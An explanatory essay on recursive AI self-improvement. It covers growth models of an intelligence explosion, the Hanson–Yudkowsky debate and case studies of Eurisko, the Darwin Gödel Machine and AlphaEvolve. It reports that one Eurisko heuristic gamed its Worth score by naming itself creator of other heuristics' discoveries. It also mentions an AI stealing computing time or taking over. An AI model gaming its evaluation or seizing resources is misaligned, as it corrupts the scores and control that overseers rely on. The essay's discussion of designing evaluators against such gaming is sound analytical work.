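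Ord cautions that, because A represents efficiency, the AI workforce in this model gets larger or faster but no individual worker has to get smarter. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that produced greater gains.

### Limits and the length of the loop

No physical quantity reaches infinity in 93 months, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models thinks otherwise. The models can still describe much of the rise before some limit takes over. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, and gaps in the available training data. A process that hits one of these may stop far below the limits of intelligence itself. In the accelerating case above, a ceiling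 at a thousand times today's efficiency would end the explosion after 70 months, with the last doubling taking less than four months.

A less familiar limit is the time each cycle of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, but real feedback comes in steps. For example, a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker picks up each increase in volume about a tenth of a second late, so the noise rises in jumps. Similarly, an AI laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one.

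Ord proves that a stepwise process of this kind can produce an infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The 1996 series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months meets this condition. Generation times of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on) also shrink towards zero, but they don't meet it because their sum grows without limit. If every generation takes at least a week, there is no infinity, however large each improvement is.

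Nuclear engineering gives a physical example, which Yudkowsky (2013) described for a different purpose in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because a small share of them came late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky noted that if the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The ratio determines whether a chain reaction sustains itself, but the generation time can change its speed by a factor of about a thousand.

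Ord thinks AI generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some improvements, such as a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, take decades. A better method for a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is a tiny part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains would soon run out. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as automation shortens the self-improvement loop, continue for a while at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and then level off. He thinks even this could be dangerous, because if automation made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade's worth of new capability.

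### Whether smarter designers make proportionally smarter machines

The model above leaves out intelligence, but Good's original argument depended on it. That argument assumes what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis". As Yudkowsky quotes it, the thesis holds that within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

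Suppose a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Intelligence then doubles every seven or eight generations and grows without limit. If each gain is only half the one before (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent), every machine still builds a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. So Good's observation that each machine could design a better one does not guarantee an explosion. The proportionality thesis does not make the process accelerate either. If every generation takes a year, it gives steady exponential growth, and acceleration requires the generations to get shorter as well.

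Computer chess looks like evidence against the thesis. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 per cent. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. If exponential inputs bring only linear gains in skill, a self-improving machine should face the same diminishing returns.

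Ord attributes the straight line to the scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. Every extra 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so plotting odds instead of ratings would show exponential growth. Nobody has shown that either scale is the natural one for chess, let alone for intelligence in general. Until someone chooses a scale, neither the proportionality thesis nor the claim that returns to intelligence diminish has a definite meaning. Switching to a logarithm can turn an exponential into a straight line, but Ord shows that it does not affect whether growth reaches infinity in finite time.

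Yudkowsky tried to get round the problem by asking about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more mental work a system gets back when it spends mental work on improving itself. He called a pessimistic answer the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts in an amount of work w gets back something like log(w), and reinvesting that adds hardly anything. Millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician would then achieve little more than one copy.

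He cited human evolution as evidence against this. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so successive large gains in ability did not require exponentially more natural selection. Human culture has since advanced while our brains have hardly changed, but an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own intelligence, so he expected its growth curve to be much steeper than ours.

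Yudkowsky called his evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution shows that blind search kept finding better brains at a roughly constant pace up to our level, but not how hard the next improvements are for engineers, who may already have found the easy ones. By contrast, economists have found that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors takes ever more researchers. But those researchers were not getting faster or smarter through their own discoveries, so the data are evidence about β, the growing difficulty, and not about whether automated effort could grow fast enough to outweigh it.

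### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improvement at length in 2008. Hanson argued that improvement is spread across an economy rather than concentrated in one machine. Yudkowsky restated this position in 2013, attributing it roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the restatement was fair. In this account, world output has grown more or less exponentially for decades, with many intelligent people reinvesting what they discover. One AI as capable as a person would be a small addition to an economy of seven billion people. No single contributor accounts for more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, so most of an AI's improvement would come from everyone else's work.

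In 1998 Hanson predicted that machine intelligence would cut the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about where growth would speed up than about whether it would. If the whole economy accelerates, no project gets far ahead of its suppliers and rivals, so a seed AI in a basement has no chance to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could improve on a much shorter cycle than an economy does. It could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, before anyone had built a new chip factory.

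*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts both positions into one model. In the model's "core loop", which can run inside one laboratory, better algorithms make more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. In the economic loops, more capable AI produces more output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. If no loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the sum of the loops' strengths, so several weak loops can sustain it together.

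So far the outside economy has contributed a great deal. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and investors rather than customers have funded most of the laboratories' spending. This fits Hanson's picture better than that of a program improving itself on its existing hardware, but it doesn't settle the debate, because the core loop was weak while people did nearly all the research. The economic loops are also slower, because they depend on building factories, power stations and data centres. If the core loop became self-sustaining, it could run well ahead of them for a time, which is the situation Yudkowsky had in mind.

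### The bootstrap fallacy

AI researchers' scepticism about self-improvement came from experience. J. S. Hall reported in 2007 that, after half a century of failed attempts, the belief in a program that could go on learning and improving itself indefinitely had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy". Solomonoff had mentioned two of these attempts in 1985. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but failed to produce good rules of thumb for its own use.

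The failures all occurred because a program with a fixed set of techniques, like the optimizing compiler, soon runs out of improvements those techniques can make. Cunningham and colleagues describe a modern version of this limit. If the code that runs a model on its chips is already at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, no amount of AI effort can more than double it. Or suppose that training has two stages, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage came to need no computing at all, the total would fall only by half. They call the result a "growth spurt" because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of whatever the AI can't improve.

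Calling the idea a fallacy goes too far, though. People learn methods that nobody built into them, by observing the world and testing ideas against it, and the argument gives no reason why a machine couldn't do the same. Most of the failed programs had little general intelligence and few ways to learn from outside. The record is good evidence that the process is hard to start, which Yudkowsky also believed, but weak evidence about how it would go once a program could do research as well as its makers. The objection does show that a self-improving system needs a continuing supply of new information. This may be a constraint today, since some researchers believe that most of the recent progress attributed to better algorithms came from better training data.

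### Chips and experiments

New information about AI comes largely from experiments, which need chips. Researchers usually test an idea by training models with and without it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and nearly all the rest went into experiments.

Suppose ten researchers share enough chips for ten experiments a week. If a million automated researchers replace them, the laboratory can still run only ten a week. The newcomers would choose better experiments and learn more from each one, so progress would speed up, but by far less than a factor of 100,000. Economists call thought and computing complements in this situation. If they are strong complements, λ in the growth equation falls as AI labour becomes abundant, and an explosion that has started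 may fizzle out.

One reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If a new method trains a model of a given quality with a tenth of the computing, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments at that quality. This helps only if small experiments still predict how large models behave, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental computing from changes in their relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

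Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a different reason for concern when they retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 that is independent of scale. If laboratories stopped adding chips, many future discoveries that depend on scale might be of little use to them. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest it may reflect what researchers chose to look for. Researchers expected to have more computing every year, so they had good reason to seek methods that work at large scale and little reason to seek others. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would search differently, though nobody knows what they would find.

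### Estimates of whether the loop sustains itself

Most of the recent estimates concern a "software intelligence explosion", meaning a self-sustaining acceleration without more chips or human researchers. The usual measure is the ratio λ/β in the growth equation, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If the ratio is above one, each round of progress makes the next one faster. The two worked cases above have ratios of 1.25 and 0.83.

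The research organization Forethought published two of the best-known estimates in 2025, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares them with his own estimate, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central ratio | Range |
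|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times by domain | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above one, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below it. The historical record is compatible with either worked case.

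Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, also objects to using a single ratio. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and divides research into many tasks, all necessary. AI can then progress in *capability*, the share of tasks it can do at all, and in *efficiency*, how much work it gets from each chip on those tasks.

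An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks while ideas get harder to find.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) by the growth in research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives the 1.07 in the table. For capability, he uses the length of the longest software tasks that models complete half the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software rather than chips, and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. This gives a ratio of 3.45,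 far above one, though the range is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22.

He then drew a random value for each input from its plausible range, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The more useful finding is that the largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more. The model also leaves out experimental computing, which probably makes an explosion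 look easier than it is. It could also make an explosion look harder than it is, because it leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to study.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to test whether the self-improvement loop, as it works now, sustains itself. They measure capability on an index compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute. The first quantity is the ratio of progress in algorithms to growth in research effort, which they set at about one because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a better algorithm raises a model's score, which they estimate from the effect of extra training computing. The third, how much one extra point on the index raises research productivity, is almost unknown, so they calculate that it would have to be at least 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself.

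The score of Anthropic's best models rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the middle of 2026. In a company survey, its engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If they had gained nothing from AI at the start of that period, this is a productivity gain of 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly ninefold gain over the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and a gain on the tasks people do overstates the gain for research as a whole, which also depends on computing. On this evidence, the loop was not sustaining itself. They add that the return on each point has been rising, so it could cross the threshold soon.

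A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 per cent a point, the loop has a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If that strength stayed constant, each 1 per cent of growth from outside, such as more chips or more staff, would produce about 0.56 per cent of further growth, which would produce 0.56 of that again, and so on to a total of about 2.3 per cent. Progress would be more than twice as fast as without the loop, but it would slow down if people stopped adding resources.

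Both calculations can be right, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI has recently added to research, while Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if AI keeps taking over tasks at the pace of the past few years. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself now could become strong enough once AI has taken over most of the human work. Both calculations rely on historical returns to research. Tadepalli's ratio for efficiency is so close to one that a small error would reverse the answer, whereas the loop that Cunningham and colleagues measured would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and experienced forecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective computing (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software) would triple by 2029.

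Better data would narrow these ranges, but Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion, because returns may later rise or fall. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would be alarming, but that pattern alone never leads to infinity. He suggests that laboratories report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Those figures would show how much shorter the loop has become and how much of it is still spent waiting for a training run to finish.

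## What self-improving systems have done so far

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves, and AI companies now use their models to do some of their research. These efforts have produced gains, including faster training of those models. But no known system has kept improving its own ability to improve without people supplying the goals, the tests or the next underlying model.

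### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University, began work in the mid-1970s on Eurisko, which Yudkowsky considered the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), an earlier program that explored mathematics using several hundred heuristics (rules of thumb). One was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that AM started with 115 concepts about sets and went on to discover arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, it made little further progress. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent, and it began defining concepts like numbers that are both odd and even.

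Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the number theory AM had reached. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown likewise attributed AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for each new field. In Eurisko, Lenat therefore stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a record with labelled slots. A "Worth" slot held a number up to 1,000, and a "My Creator" slot named the person or heuristic responsible for the concept. This format let heuristics examine, change and combine other heuristics.

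Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, described the program's working cycle:

1. Collect examples of a new concept.
2. Look for patterns in them, and for exceptions to the patterns.
3. Form hypotheses and run experiments to test them.
4. Define new concepts that make the useful hypotheses shorter to state, and start again with those.
5. From time to time, turn what has worked into a new heuristic.
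6. Very occasionally, change how the program represents its knowledge.

Lenat added the fifth and sixth steps after seeing where AM failed.

Lenat's best-known experiment used Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Each ship involves about fifty design decisions, far too many for a computer to try every combination. Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game, and the program repeatedly simulated battles and adjusted its fleet. When it found that enough armour would stop energy guns, for example, it lowered the Worth of its energy-gun concept from 500 to 100.

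After about 10,000 battles, Eurisko had settled on a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty agile ships, each with one enormous gun. In its first battle at the 1981 national championship, Eurisko's fleet lost 50 ships but sank 19 of its opponent's 20, and it won the tournament. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the event. Lenat won again, because some of Eurisko's heuristics were general enough to work under the new rules.

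Lenat did much of the work himself. He left the program running overnight, and each morning he encouraged the promising conjectures and deleted the mistakes. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said neither could have won alone. Some later commentators suspect that even 40 per cent is too much credit for the program. *Found*, a post on a retrocomputing forum, reports that AM's source code, and possibly Eurisko's, has turned up in public archives, so others may be able to check.

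Eurisko could also change its own code. After Lenat gave it concepts about Lisp, the language he had written it in, it made parts of itself more efficient. But its ability to change its own rules led to faults that Lenat had to catch himself. Johnson describes a new heuristic whose Worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. It looked for concepts with high Worth and entered its own name as their creator, so it received credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Some other new heuristics did little except trigger themselves in an endless loop.

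Lenat also recognized that Eurisko could run its own experiments only in fields that a computer can simulate or define exactly, such as mathematics, games and programming. Given a simulator of Newton's physics, he wrote, it could never discover relativity, because it would be "trapped in whatever world the simulation defined". Eurisko's heuristics for improving heuristics never became good enough to keep the program improving itself, and Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

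### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Eurisko had to find useful changes by varying and combining small rules. A language model trained on enormous amounts of code can propose a sensible change to a program it has not seen before. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that uses this ability to edit its own code. The agent evaluates its changes with tests instead of the proofs required by the Gödel machine.

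The agent consists of a language model and the scaffolding around it. At the start, the scaffolding gave the model just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The agent could rewrite the scaffolding but not the model. Each round has five steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
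2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system gives the child ten coding tasks to check that it can still edit code, then more tasks if it does well.
5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The experiments used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix problems in existing Python projects, often by changing several files. Polyglot mostly asks for a solution from scratch, in one of several languages. After 80 rounds on each benchmark, the team also tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark they had not evolved on. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

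| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model used in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |

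The improvements were practical. The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model call to pick the best. These features help with almost any coding task, so the agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, and the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

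The evolved agent's performance on SWE-bench also depended heavily on the model. It scored 33 per cent with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the original scaffolding, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done slightly worse than the older Claude 3.5. Better scaffolding let the agent use ability that the newer model already had.

Two control experiments each removed part of the design to test whether it mattered. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never modified their successors. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is the best evidence that the full system was getting better at improving itself, at least a little. In the other control, the system kept only its latest working version, so a bad change made later improvements harder. The full system's archive let it return to an earlier agent or keep building on one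 whose score had dropped. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two changes that lowered the score.

The best agent performed about as well on SWE-bench as the strongest open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced, but worse than the best closed systems. A run took about two weeks and incurred high model fees. Zhang and colleagues report steady rather than accelerating progress, and don't know whether a longer run would have brought further improvement. The agent couldn't change its language model, the benchmark or the procedure for choosing parents. The researchers suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training code and train a new model, but they did not attempt this.

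### AlphaEvolve

People give Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve a program to improve and a way to score the results, and it searches for better versions. It has affected the training of the models it runs on, but it does not edit itself.

In AlphaEvolve, a system described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores the program's performance with one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then picks some earlier versions from a database and shows them to a language model along with their scores. The model proposes edits. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the new program, stores it with its score, and repeats the cycle. The 2025 system used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. A short preliminary test weeds out faulty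 programs before the full evaluation, which can take around 100 hours of computing.

One task was to speed up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini. Chips divide a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the hardware and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes, while the engineers kept the other half for testing. Its rule made the routine 23 per cent faster on average than the existing expert-written rule did, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The white paper reports that engineering time fell from several months to days, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a fall from weeks to days.

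AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It sped up one implementation of attention, a central operation in language models, by 32 per cent. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips, although another tool detected the same inefficiency later in the design process.

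A 1 per cent saving is small compared with ordinary progress. Tadepalli estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 1 per cent gain amounts to about four days of progress, though the comparison is rough because his figure comes mainly from the cost of running models, not training them. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loop for improving the next AlphaEvolve takes months.

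Google has used the system more widely since then. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, engineers now regularly use it to help design the next generation of AI chips. It took two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, while earlier work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google selected these successes itself, and the update doesn't give the number of failed attempts or the total effect on Gemini's development. The Klarna result is far larger than the 1 per cent saving on Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already optimized Gemini's training heavily.

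Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version and reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The method therefore does not depend on Google's private software, though it still needs a capable language model.

### Letting the system edit more of itself

More recent systems relax some of the limits on the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by estimating how productive an agent's whole family line will be, instead of relying on the agent's own score. An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants, as the two dips in the earlier experiment showed. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it is working on a software problem.

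According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes further by making the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and has produced gains in more than one field. This is closer to recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, because the system can replace its method of improvement as well as the thing it improves. It still relies on a language model that other people trained. An editable improvement procedure also gives the system more ways to go wrong, so it needs a good test of whether a change has helped.

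### Why the test matters

Eurisko tested its proposals in simulated battles, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding benchmarks, and AlphaEvolve uses whatever evaluation function an engineer writes. Language models make proposals easy to generate, so the difficult part is deciding which ones to keep. Suppose a system tests a thousand proposed changes, of which only two are useful, and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the rest. About ten useless changes would get through, so most of the approved changes would be useless.

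For this reason, Google's engineers tried to make it hard for AlphaEvolve to score well without doing the job. In the tiling task, AlphaEvolve could change how the chip divided a multiplication but not the multiplication itself, so it could not gain speed by giving wrong answers. For the attention code, the engineers compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed the final version was correct for every possible input.

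Few tasks can be checked this well. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, since only some experiments in the natural sciences can run without people. Lenat identified nearly the same limit in 1983. Language models propose much better candidates than earlier systems did, but someone who wants a better drug or theory of physics still has to test the candidates in the real world.

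Even in mathematics, stating the goal can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding tasks will also be better at modifying itself, which is reasonable because changing its own scaffolding is a coding task. But benchmark scores don't measure properties such as security and readability, and the researchers warn that repeated selection could amplify faults that the scores miss. They ran their agents in isolated environments and recorded every change so that people could trace the source of a problem.

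### Training on one's own output

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains why a language model still needs tests even though it can write unlimited training data for its successor. A successor that reproduces its predecessor's output perfectly is no improvement, and there is no reason to expect the differences in an imperfect copy to be improvements.

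The differences are often harmful. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences a model writes, and the model writes a thousand sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, a successor trained only on those sentences cannot recover the fact, and neither can any later model in the line. Over many generations, rare information disappears and errors can accumulate, which researchers call model collapse.

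Adding outside information can prevent it. Zenil and colleagues use a simple model in which each generation learns from a mixture of its predecessor's output and correct external data. If a₁ is the external share in the first generation, a₂ in the second and so on, the fraction of the original error left after *t* generations is

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₜ)

If a tenth of each generation's data comes from outside, about 12 per cent of the original error remains after 20 generations. The error still goes to zero if the outside share shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But if the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the original error always remains. The calculation leaves out new errors from limited samples, so real systems may need more correction than it suggests.

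Outside information can come from running code as well as from people. A model can write a thousand solutions to programming problems, run them all, and keep only those that work. The results are new information, so training on the filtered set can produce a better model. Novikov and colleagues suggest similarly training future Gemini models on the results of AlphaEvolve's search. Zenil and colleagues warn of a loop in which one family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements. In such a loop, a rising score may mean only that the models agree with one another more.

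The full title of their paper says that self-improvement and the Singularity "Are Not Near" without symbolic model synthesis, by which they mean building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them against evidence. A neural network that does this counts, and so does a machine that runs its own experiments with little human help. The argument is narrower than the title because it rules out self-improvement only in a sealed loop, where the machine cannot find out when it is wrong.

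### AI research inside the laboratories

AI research includes a lot of work with clear tests, such as making code run faster, and some without, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. The leading companies have published several measures of how much of this work their models do, but these are all self-reported and measure different things.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in May 2026 Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure does not measure Claude's share of the decisions. Anthropic added that human review had become a bottleneck.

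In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so the ratings might have the same blind spots as the models being rated.

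In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

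These figures don't measure how much faster AI is improving as a result. In a September 2026 system card, a company's published account of a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up in progress that it could attribute to AI. This is consistent with the 26 per cent figure. If the work Claude leads took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The engineers' estimate that AI makes them four times as productive is harder to reconcile with the system card, unless much of their extra output does little to speed up research or has to wait for review and computing.

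Independent evidence is scarcer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave the research questions behind two unpublished papers to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who were asked to judge the results, rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

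Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the result is consistent with the rest of the record. Agents get an error message when code fails to run, but they get no comparable signal when an experiment does not address the research question. If this is the main weakness, a higher share of AI-written code will not by itself produce an automated researcher.

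### What researchers and sceptics make of it

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen of them described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would follow and when, and academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

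That last figure probably overstates concern among AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and recruited ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so the answers predate most of the results from 2026.

Twenty participants had a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. One argument for internal use was that computing power is scarce. A participant suggested that $100,000 of it might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a company could gain more by using the model than by selling access. If companies keep these models to themselves, outsiders trying to follow what happens next will depend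 even more on the companies' own measures.

El Louadi (2025) is much more sceptical in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues that nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that every experiment had levelled off after one or two cycles of modest gains. He adds that people created all the major new AI designs of 2023 to 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine contradicts the claim about one or two cycles, since it was still finding better agents well into its 80 rounds. But people chose its goal and supplied its model, so it does not refute his broader claim about autonomous self-improvement.

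He also points out that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The fall in gains is weak evidence, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. The spending figures are better evidence for his view that people and money were still driving progress, and they are consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the self-improvement loop was not yet sustaining itself.

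### Compared with the seed AI of 2001

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest in form to what Yudkowsky described. It reads its own source code, changes it, and uses the changed version to make the next change. But most of its intelligence is in the underlying language model, which it can't change and which a company has to train. Switching that model from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while keeping the evolved scaffolding fixed, added 26.5 points on SWE-bench, nearly as much as the 30 points that 80 rounds of self-modification had added with Claude 3.5.

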